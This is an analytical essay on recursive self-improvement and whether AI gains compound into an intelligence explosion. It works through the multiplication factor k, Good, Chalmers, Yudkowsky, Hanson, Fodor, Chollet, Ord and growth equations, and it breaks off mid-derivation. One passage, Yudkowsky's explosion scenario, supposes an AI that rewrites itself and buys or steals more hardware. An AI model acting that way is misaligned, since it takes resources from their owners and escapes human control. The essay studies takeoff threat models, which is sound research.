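# Recursive self-improvement and the claim that each gain in intelligence unlocks more than one further unit of gain

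## Self-improvement as a feedback loop, and the number that decides its course

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce better ones still. People may do part of the work. Most of the interest in it comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by the process itself. How likely that is depends on how much further gain each gain produces. The gains grow from round to round if each unit leads to more than one further unit, but they shrink and the process winds down if each leads to less than one.

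The statistician I. J. Good first made the argument in 1965, in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

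Everything up to "unquestionably" follows from the definition, because a machine that designs better than people do can build something better than people can build. But Good doesn't say how much better. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a simple counterexample in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. J. S. Hall describes a starker case, in which people might in time build a machine that equals them, and that machine might build another equal, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement.

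### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In the narrow sense, recursive self-improvement means that a program edits itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system both for its tasks and for further improvement. The strictest version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

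Self-editing does not guarantee a lasting loop, though. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, can optimise its own code. It then runs faster, but it still applies the same optimisations, so optimising itself again brings no further gain. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares this with buying a single bond.

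The inclusive sense does not require that one program do the editing. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He counts cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, as well as systems that improve their own files and systems that build an entirely new successor. He also includes loops whose gains explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops that quickly fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the "self" is then purely structural, meaning that the process of improvement refers back to itself. This sense is arguably closer to what Good had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing feedback in technological development, which can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together.

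From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has the inclusive sense. This choice matters for reading the literature because the term is used so broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, found "self-improvement" used for everything from a model revising its own draft answer to systems that conduct AI research autonomously. A model that revises a draft without changing its weights doesn't get better at revising the next one.

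Meeting the inclusive definition proves very little about a system. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could be described as contributing to its own improvement. The economist Robin Hanson had made the same point in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that tools have always helped to make other tools, and that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's group gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, and also demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and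 the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

Yudkowsky replied that loops differ in how fast their output becomes a new input, and that this difference explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Neither man doubted that the loop existed, but they disagreed about its strength.

A loop is self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating progress without growing inputs from outside it. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by holding outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, fixed and asking whether AI systems alone could accelerate progress. Even if a company handed every research task to AI, progress could still slow if new ideas became hard enough to find. For this reason, they also reject Good's word "unquestionably".

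### The multiplication factor

In the simplest model, the strength of a feedback loop depends only on the multiplication factor, k, which is the further gain that one unit of gain produces in the next round. A round is one pass through the loop, in which better AI systems contribute to research that produces a still better system.

Start with one unit of gain and add nothing more from outside. The next round brings k units. Those k units each bring k more, which makes k², and the round after that brings k³. The total is

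S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides of S = 1 + k + k² + … by k gives kS = k + k² + k³ + …. Subtracting this from the original series leaves S − kS = 1, so S = 1/(1 − k). This step is valid only when k is below 1. At k = 1 each round adds one full unit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

| k | Total after 10 terms | Total after 100 terms | Eventual total |
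|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | no limit |

Small differences in k matter much more when k is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the eventual total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the total from 10 to 100. An estimate of 0.95, give or take 0.05, is therefore compatible with anything from a tenfold return to an unlimited one. It is also hard to tell from the early rounds whether k is above or below 1. After ten rounds, a loop with k = 0.99 has produced 9.6 units and one with k = 1.01 has produced 10.5, which would be hard to distinguish with a noisy measure of progress.

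A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress greatly. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of gain every round, whatever the AI systems do. Each unit leads to a series of smaller and smaller further gains, which add to those from other rounds. Progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) units per round. With k = 0.9, that is ten times the pace humans would manage alone. The loop is not self-sustaining, because progress decays to nothing if the humans stop contributing.

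So a fast pace is weak evidence that k exceeds 1. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a sequence in which each successor can make comparable further improvements with less work. He argues that progress can accelerate without meeting that criterion, because more contributors, more machines and better ways of sharing results can outweigh the rising effort each improvement requires.

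The table assumes that k stays the same from round to round, and there is no good reason to expect that. A recent model by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences shows what might move it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "recursive reproduction number", a close relative of k with the same threshold at 1:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that better AI gives to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that gets through testing, review and training to the successor system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. With a = 2 and σ = 1, R is 0.8 if 40% of the boost gets through. If a laboratory reorganises its work so that 60% gets through, R rises to 1.2, even though its models are no more capable than before. The threshold in this model is therefore not a particular level of intelligence. Extra computing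 power or researchers speed up progress in the minimal version of the model but do not change R.

R can also fall. If an approach to AI has a limit, progress becomes harder near it, σ rises without bound, and R drops towards zero. Self-amplification can therefore be real and fast but temporary. Burtsev adds that laboratories can speed up each other's progress, an effect that a study of one company would miss. Suppose that a unit of gain at either of two laboratories brings 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other, through published results, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has a k of 0.6, but the two together have a k of 1.1. These are made-up numbers in a theoretical model, and Burtsev offers his own simulations as demonstrations, not forecasts. Still, the example shows that the value of k depends on which system it describes.

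### Fermi's pile

The letter k and the idea of a chain reaction come from nuclear physics. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the question with the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons. For the pile, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced this way. Adding bricks raised k because a neutron had more chances to hit uranium before escaping.

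Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down while the team added the last layer. The team then drew one rod out in six-inch steps. At each step the neutron level rose and flattened out at a new steady value, just as progress does in the example of the human researchers above. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that this time the trace would climb and not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. That makes about fourteen doublings, or a factor of some 16,000, from a k of only 1.0006. (The leisurely pace depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late, so it was a matter of timing as well as of k.)

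Yudkowsky cautions that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. He uses the pile as a simple process to start from before turning to a more complicated one. The differences between the two are large. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, but nobody understands the design of minds well enough to make the equivalent calculation. A capable AI system might also work around an obstacle to its own improvement, whereas bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out. Finally, the neutrons in a pile have no effect on how many bricks it contains, but in AI research the thing that grows may itself change k, raising it by improving research methods or lowering it by using up the easy discoveries.

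### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky describes what the world might look like for three ranges of k. He calls k below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, cognitive work has steeply diminishing returns because most search problems require exponentially more computing for each further improvement in performance. Engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it achieves less than he did, because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million copies might achieve only a little more than one. Such machines would not be worth the cost of building them, and life would go on mostly as before.

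If k is just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The model is the world economy, where many clever agents reinvest what they earn and growth has been roughly exponential for decades. AI systems join it gradually, no single system matters much, and growth speeds up over time. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Even this gradual change would be fast by today's standards, since Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

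The third case is the "intelligence explosion" proper, with k far above 1 and short rounds. People have never been able to use science to give themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI system could do the equivalent for itself. In this scenario, the first system to get sustained returns from self-improvement rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware. It then becomes capable enough to develop molecular manufacturing, which it uses to make far faster processors.

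Yudkowsky warns that the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several independent dimensions into one, and that the step from each argument to its scenario is open to dispute. For example, k below 1 does not imply the fizzle scenario, in which AI hardly matters. When k is 0.9, the loop multiplies the pace of human research by ten. AI could also be worth a great deal to the economy while contributing little to its own improvement, whatever the value of k.

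### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument with an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than its maker exceeds its maker by δ. If that machine can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, and so on, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers regards the thesis, which keeps the series going, as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Yudkowsky quotes a later, sharper wording from 2012, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

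An increase of δ for an increase of δ is k = 1. The claim that each gain unlocks more than one further unit is stronger, and Chalmers does not need it, because equal steps will climb to any height if there are enough of them. He does not need the steps to go on for ever either, and suggests that a run of a hundred or so might do. If each step is a 10% improvement and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. It follows that the thesis can be false and superintelligence still arrive. With k = 0.99 every step is slightly smaller than the one before, yet the steps add up to a hundred times the first, about twice what the climb requires. (All of this depends on the units. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.)

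The thesis also differs from the claim about k because it concerns what a system has the capacity to design, while k measures only the gains that are achieved. Chalmers sets aside "defeaters", meaning anything that stops a system from using that capacity, such as a war, a lack of motivation, or a decision to prevent the research. A design that nobody has the chips to train is consistent with the thesis but adds nothing to k, so the thesis could be fully true even if k were below 1.

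Besides diminishing returns and an upper limit on intelligence, Chalmers lists another way the thesis could fail, which is perhaps the most awkward for anyone who wants to measure k. Intelligence may not correlate closely with skill at design, so a more intelligent system may not be a better designer of AI. A gain in one could then feed back strongly while a gain in the other hardly fed back at all, and the same laboratory would have two quite different values of k.

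## What grows: g, breadth of problem-solving, or skill at AI research

The value of k depends on which kind of gain is counted, so a laboratory can have two values of k at once. Some writers count gains in g, the general factor behind scores on human intelligence tests. Others count gains in breadth, the range of kinds of problem that a mind can solve, or in skill at AI research. The claim that each gain unlocks more than one further unit could be true of one of these and false of another.

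### What g is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. The correlation between marks in French and marks in English, for example, was 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. Spearman's explanation was that every mark reflects one general ability, g, plus something peculiar to the subject:

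mark in a subject = loading × g + remainder

The marks are in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loading is the correlation between the subject and g. If the remainders are uncorrelated with one another, two subjects can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Factor analysis works backwards from the table of correlations to find the loadings whose products come closest to reproducing it. For Spearman's pupils, the loadings were 0.88 for French and 0.80 for English. Their product is 0.70, close to the 0.67 in the data.

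The square of a subject's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for, which is 77% for French. The average of these squares over all the tests is the "variance explained". In modern sets of intelligence tests, g usually explains about 40% to 50% of the variance.

This makes g a good summary of how people rank, but a poor unit for measuring growth. The equation doesn't fix the scale of g, because doubling everyone's g and halving every loading would leave the predicted marks unchanged. The zero point is also arbitrary. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points by convention, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, and no score represents zero intelligence.

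The multiplication factor only compares one gain with the next, so it doesn't need a scale with a true zero, but it does need a point to be worth the same everywhere on the scale. IQ points are equal only in the sense that each covers the same width of a bell curve, and the test makers chose the curve. An IQ of 400 would also be meaningless, because it would be 20 standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to compare against.

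### The argument for breadth

The main alternative comes from Yudkowsky's side of the debate, and it has three premises:

1. g describes differences among people, whose brains all have nearly the same design.
2. What separates humans from chimpanzees is the range of problems that humans can learn to solve.
3. Improving AI draws on many kinds of problem, from algorithms to chip supply and raising money.

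If all three hold, breadth is the quantity to track, because a broader system can work on more of the tasks required to improve itself.

The premise about g follows from the way factor analysis works, because it relies on correlations, which reflect only what varies. Nearly everyone who sits an intelligence test has language, a working long-term memory and the ability to pursue a simple goal, so these abilities add nothing to g, however essential they are. AI systems do differ in such respects. A language model could pass a written law exam and still lack the lasting memory it would need to handle a client's case over a year. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, which also published Yudkowsky's paper, makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue and Google Maps. A score for the "overall intelligence" of either would hide important skills and deficits, and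 there is no obvious reason to expect a number even as informative as g.

Yudkowsky begins his comparison between species by observing that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He describes human thought as "significantly more generally applicable across domains". Chimpanzees are the more telling comparison because they are close relatives, with brains about a third the size of ours. Humans outdo them at shipbuilding, algebra and medicine alike, though we can hardly have evolved specifically to do algebra.

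An essay in The New Atlantis argues that it is not really meaningful to ask whether dogs, chimpanzees or crows are more intelligent, because there are many measures for many types of cognition and no single measure of the whole. Dogs respond to human tones of voice, gestures and subtle body language in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but they cannot use tools as crows do.

This is a good objection to ranking every species on a single scale, but the argument for breadth does not require such a ranking. If one mind can learn nearly everything another can and much more, it is broader however one counts. Humans and chimpanzees come close to that case, but dogs and crows do not. Breadth has no natural unit either, since learning calculus might add one new kind of problem or fifty, depending on how one sorts problems into kinds. So breadth is a better answer than g to what has to grow, but it does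 not give a value for k.

The premise about improving AI depends on how many ways there are to improve it. Yudkowsky includes an AI rewriting its own code, writing a successor, building a better chip factory, or earning money to buy more server time. Ord adds better tools for making chips, better chip designs for existing factories, cheaper or more effective training, and changes to the software that surrounds a model. These require mathematics, experimental work, industrial engineering and commercial judgement.

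Breadth makes the feedback loop strong only if different jobs share much of their underlying work, such as planning, noticing errors, or modelling how something behaves. Better error-spotting might then help with algorithms, chip layouts and contracts together, and whatever it contributed to the next system would bring gains in all of them. A system could also be broad because it contains many unrelated skills, each of which someone had to improve separately, but then the loop would not be strong. Believers and sceptics disagree mainly about how much the jobs share.

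### Yudkowsky's definition, and his warning about definitions

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue did when it steered chess games towards winning positions. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection. Natural selection works across many domains, and has produced wings, eyes and immune systems, but it takes far longer and needs far more trial and error.

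On this definition, an intelligence can improve by hitting a narrower target, using less computation, or working across a wider range of domains. A faster chess program improves in only one of these ways. Breadth is only one part of the definition, which doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of improvement against another.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a definition of intelligence should settle anything either. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. Defining fire as "the release of phlogiston" would build a theory into the question, so they would do better to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. He admits that his own definition, which he devised for other work, may not suit the study of an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record. Observable quantities may work better.

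Yudkowsky uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to show how a definition can decide too much of an argument. One proposal holds that a system improves itself only if it raises its own Kolmogorov complexity while isolated from the world. Under that definition, self-improvement provably can go no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky argues that this proof is reassuring only if a machine needs that kind of increase to do anything important. In his view, a program that worked on its own code for a week and became able to predict protein structures would have improved in every sense that matters, whatever the definition implied.

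The warning applies equally to his own side. Defining intelligence broadly enough to include AI research does not show that k is above 1.

### Hanson: many skills and no single lever

Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a central ability in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a blog post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion inside one AI project.) Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean ability averaged over many mental tasks. In his view, brains handle those tasks with a large stock of well-honed modules, and programmers have spent decades building a comparable stock of software. Progress comes from improving many modules and finding new ways to combine them. If he is right, there is no single part of the system whose improvement would improve all the others.

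Hanson points out that a common factor would appear even if the mind's modules varied independently, so the existence of g need not count against his view. Suppose that each mind has 100 modules, that these vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 modules, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis of many such tests would find one general factor that explains half of the variance, about what psychologists find in people. Yet these minds contain nothing general, and improving one module makes a small difference to about half of the tests and none to the rest.

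The other side replies that humans became better than their relatives at a huge variety of tasks within a short evolutionary time, too short for evolution to have improved each ability separately. Hanson thinks that human modules differ from those of other primates just enough to let people pass innovations on, and that culture produced most of the remaining advantage. Deciding between these views requires evidence from the hominid record.

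Recent AI is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view. Developers now use one general procedure to train a single large model that can translate, program and draft legal documents. Larger training runs have tended to improve many of these skills together, which is evidence that one method can increase ability broadly. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could use that method on itself, because much of the method consists of adding computing power and data, which an AI can do only if it can earn, build or otherwise obtain more.

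### Is there a g for AI?

Several groups have applied the psychologists' methods to AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that all the tests correlated positively with one another. They also found a general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns.

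Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The first sum captured about 80% of the variation among the models, a much larger share than g captures among people, and the first three together captured about 97%. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) of 29 models on 27 tasks found less unity, and they preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

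More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to its own collection of benchmark results in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The largest component again reflected general capability. Models that scored high on a second, weaker component were relatively good at long tasks that use tools and relatively poor at mathematics and vision. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to score high on it.

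The 80% is easy to over-interpret. If someone tested children aged five to fifteen together, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that was mostly age. Similarly, later AI models usually have more computing power, better data and better training methods, so they beat earlier ones on almost everything. Many of the 591 models are also variants of the same few originals, so they amount to far fewer than 591 independent cases. The percentage also depends on the tests. A set of written exams will give a larger general factor than one that also includes driving a car and running a business for a year.

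These studies count against an extreme version of Hanson's view, in which progress on one benchmark would barely predict progress on another. But correlations between models cannot show that improving one skill improves the others. Hanson's independent modules would also produce a general factor, as would a steady rise in spending. To estimate k, a researcher would have to make a system better at one kind of work and then measure how much that adds to the next system.

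### Fodor: two meanings of "intelligence"

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that Bostrom's case for an explosion looks sound only because the meaning of "intelligence" shifts partway through. When Bostrom says in his book that a machine more intelligent than people would be better at building AI, "intelligence" covers nearly everything human minds can do, including building AI. When he later says that intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its current level, it has to be a single quantity that can go into an equation. Fodor also finds a narrower use, in which it means skill at prediction and planning.

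He presents this as a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of distinct abilities, there may be no single variable to put in the equation, and no reason to expect an overall increase to feed back on itself. If intelligence is a single quantity like IQ, the equation makes sense, but a system could have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI. The second problem is close to the weakness Chalmers conceded in his own thesis, that intelligence may not correlate with skill at design.

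One reader of Fodor's post replied that separate abilities could reinforce one another, so the equation would need several variables and not one. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a system has two abilities, algorithm design and chip design, and that neither does anything for itself. One unit of gain in algorithm design leads to 0.6 units in chip design in the next round, because better programs help to lay out circuits. One unit in chip design leads to 2 units in algorithm design, because faster chips allow more experiments. A unit of gain in algorithms then becomes 0.6 in chips, 1.2 in algorithms, 0.72 in chips and 1.44 in algorithms. The gains grow by 20% every two rounds, though each ability taken alone has a k of zero. (These figures are invented.)

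With more abilities, the links form a matrix in which each entry is the further gain in one ability from a unit of gain in another. The counterpart of k is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which the gains multiply each round once their proportions settle. In the example, it is the square root of 1.2, about 1.095. If the link from algorithms to chips were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the eigenvalue would be about 0.894 and the gains would shrink toward zero.

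Fodor accepted that abilities might reinforce each other, but said that Bostrom had not argued for this. He added that abilities might also interfere with each other, and that with dozens of them the interactions would become very complex. Some abilities may also be unrelated, as designing a better chess program may have nothing to do with playing chess.

Fodor is right about the burden of proof. Thirty abilities would have 900 links between them, and nobody has measured more than a few links of this kind. But the example removes the dilemma, because a loop can sustain itself without a single quantity called intelligence. Skill at a task doesn't even have to help directly with improving that skill. Fodor also cited the history of AI as evidence that progress comes from many optimisations for particular tasks. That was a fairer description in 2018, before general-purpose language models became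 the leading systems.

### Chollet: intelligence and its setting

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea of a free-standing general ability. He held that a mind is intelligent in relation to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably do badly, because much of what makes human thought effective depends on human senses and hands and on growing up among people. Chollet also argued that most problem-solving ability lies outside any one brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and concluded that improving the brain alone would soon run into limits in everything around it.

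He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. This part of the argument is weak because the average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. A mind can be far more general than a chimpanzee's without being good at every problem a mathematician could define.

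The point about setting is better, but it doesn't rule out wide generality either. Humans evolved to find food and deal with one another, yet they discovered the law of gravity, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "by looking at wandering lights in the sky". They relied heavily on instruments, books and schools, but people built those too. A mind that can improve its setting has another way to feed gains back into its own abilities, and an AI system in a laboratory starts with the books and most of the tools.

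Part of the objection still holds, because k depends on the laboratory as well as the model. The same model would contribute more to AI research in a laboratory with plenty of chips and quick tests than in one where each result waits a month for review. Burtsev's reproduction number also depends on the laboratory, since it includes the share of each improvement that reaches the successor. Measuring the model outside the organisation that uses it would leave that share out.

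In 2019 Chollet proposed his own measure of intelligence. As Ord describes it, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so the measure is capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing. A laboratory that got better results only by spending ten times as much would not have made its system more intelligent in this sense, though the system might well be more useful for building the next one.

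### Could skill at AI research be enough?

Recursive self-improvement might require skill at AI research rather than general ability. A system might be poor at law, medicine and conversation and still build a successor that is better at AI research and no better at anything else.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a toy calculation to show why a lopsided system might be more powerful than a balanced one. It treats a system's power as the product of three kinds of intelligence, a rule that seems to favour balance because it penalises weakness in any of them. A balanced system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while one with 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000 and one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three systems take the same effort to build, the most specialised is the best choice. The post suggests that this could happen if recursive self-improvement is easier in narrow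 domains.

There is some reason to think that skill at AI research is easier to improve. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Parts of AI research suit this method well, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a new training method lowers the error. Ord adds that performance may level off where no such check exists. An AI could therefore keep getting better at programming AI without getting better at judging which research is worth doing.

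But that last example also suggests that AI research requires broader abilities than chess does. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI, a program without the data or the design to succeed at anything but chess. A researcher has to choose problems, write code, design experiments, find out why a result is wrong and persuade others to fund the next attempt. A system that did all of this would be quite broad, even if it knew little about medicine.

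How broad the AI's skills must be depends on how much of the work people do. In a company, people can raise the money, order the chips and decide what to study, while AI systems write and test the code. Skill at writing and testing code alone can raise k as long as people keep up with the other work. It is much less likely to produce a self-sustaining loop, because people must still supply everything the system cannot do. The breadth argument is therefore most convincing for a loop that runs without people, and weaker for the kind that companies have now.

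### The choice of scale can change k

Even if the disputants agreed on which ability to measure, they would still have to agree on a scale for it, a problem that Ord considers much less widely recognised. He gives the example of chess. Programmers often say that chess programs have improved roughly linearly, which is true of their Elo ratings, the usual scale. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially.

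The same can happen to k. Suppose four successive machines average one mistake in every 2, 4, 8 and 16 tasks.

| Measure | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per mistake | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Number of doublings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of tasks done correctly | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 0.5 |

Each gain is twice the one before when measured in tasks per mistake, equal to the one before when measured in doublings of that number, and half the one before when measured in the share of correct answers. The same results from the same machines therefore give a k above 1, equal to 1 or below 1, depending on the measure.

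Ord points out that a widely used measure, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, has a similar property. It expresses a model's ability roughly as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Ord compares it to the average time between failures. It could in principle go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. That system might still be bad at learning from few examples or coming up with new ideas, and another could be far better at harder problems of the same kind.

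Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If a model has one of them reaching infinity at a finite date, the other reaches infinity at the same date. An ability and its logarithm are similar, but tasks per mistake and the share of correct answers are not, because a share cannot pass 100%. The weaker claim that growth is faster than exponential may not hold after a switch to a logarithm, even though the two measures are similar.

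One solution is to measure something that has a unit outside the test. Many recent economic models use the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing. If a new method halves the computing that a job requires, the same chips can do twice as much of it, however efficient the system already was. Ord observes that these models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. In the version by Davidson and colleagues that he discusses, AI can already do research as well as a person at the start, so it already has the breadth that research requires. After that, the amount of research that the same computers can do grows.

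## From one more unit to a growth curve

The same series of machines can have a k of 2 if we count gains in units and a k of 1 if we count them in doublings. Choosing a natural unit, such as work per unit of computing, does not determine k, because we can still count gains either in that unit or in doublings of it.

The claim that each gain unlocks more than one further unit must therefore be stated in a way that does not depend on this choice. The usual approach is to ask how the rate of improvement depends on the level AI has already reached.

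### The growth equation

Let A be the level of ability and dA/dt the rate at which it improves. The standard equation is

dA/dt = aA^p

where a is a constant that sets the overall pace and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the rate of improvement changes by a factor of 2^p. The climb from 2 to 4 is also twice as long as the climb from 1 to 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

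| p | How A grows | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | as the square root of time | 4 times | no limit |
| 0 | in a straight line | 2 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | as the square of time | 1.41 times | no limit |
| 1 | exponentially | the same | no limit |
| 1.5 | to infinity at a finite date | 0.71 times | 3.4 times the first |
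| 2 | to infinity at a finite date | 0.5 times | 2 times the first |

When p is below 1, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two years. In general, if A starts out growing at a rate g, it reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)g). If A starts out growing at 10% a year, that is ten years when p is 2 and a hundred years when p is 1.1.

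Ord calls this singular growth, and he is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system will follow it all the way. Something will presumably slow the process first, as crowding slows a growing population of animals. The equation can still be useful until then, because the last doublings before the finite date are so short that an equation that fits only briefly may describe an enormous range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in a finite time, a much stricter use of the term than Good's.

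For a long time, the human population grew as if it would become infinite in a finite time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that it took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, and that the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They attribute this to more people bringing more ideas about farming as well as more farmers, so that output more than doubled when the population did. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate over the past million years had been roughly proportional to the size of the population, which corresponds to a p of 2. But the growth rate has fallen since the late 1960s, so the population is no longer on a path to infinity.

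A k above 1 is a weaker condition than a p above 1. When p is 0.5, the levels in successive years might be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, with gains of 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each gain is larger than the last, so k stays above 1, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before. The two conditions agree if one counts gains in doublings, because the number of doublings per year rises when p is above 1 and falls when p is below 1. A p above 1 therefore means that each doubling leads to more than one further doubling in the same length of time, which is the version of the claim that produces explosive growth.

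### What a change of scale leaves alone

Suppose that one researcher measures ability by A and a colleague prefers B = A^c, where c is some positive number. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = cA^(c−1) × aA^p = acA^(p+c−1)

Since A = B^(1/c), this becomes

dB/dt = acB^(1 + (p−1)/c)

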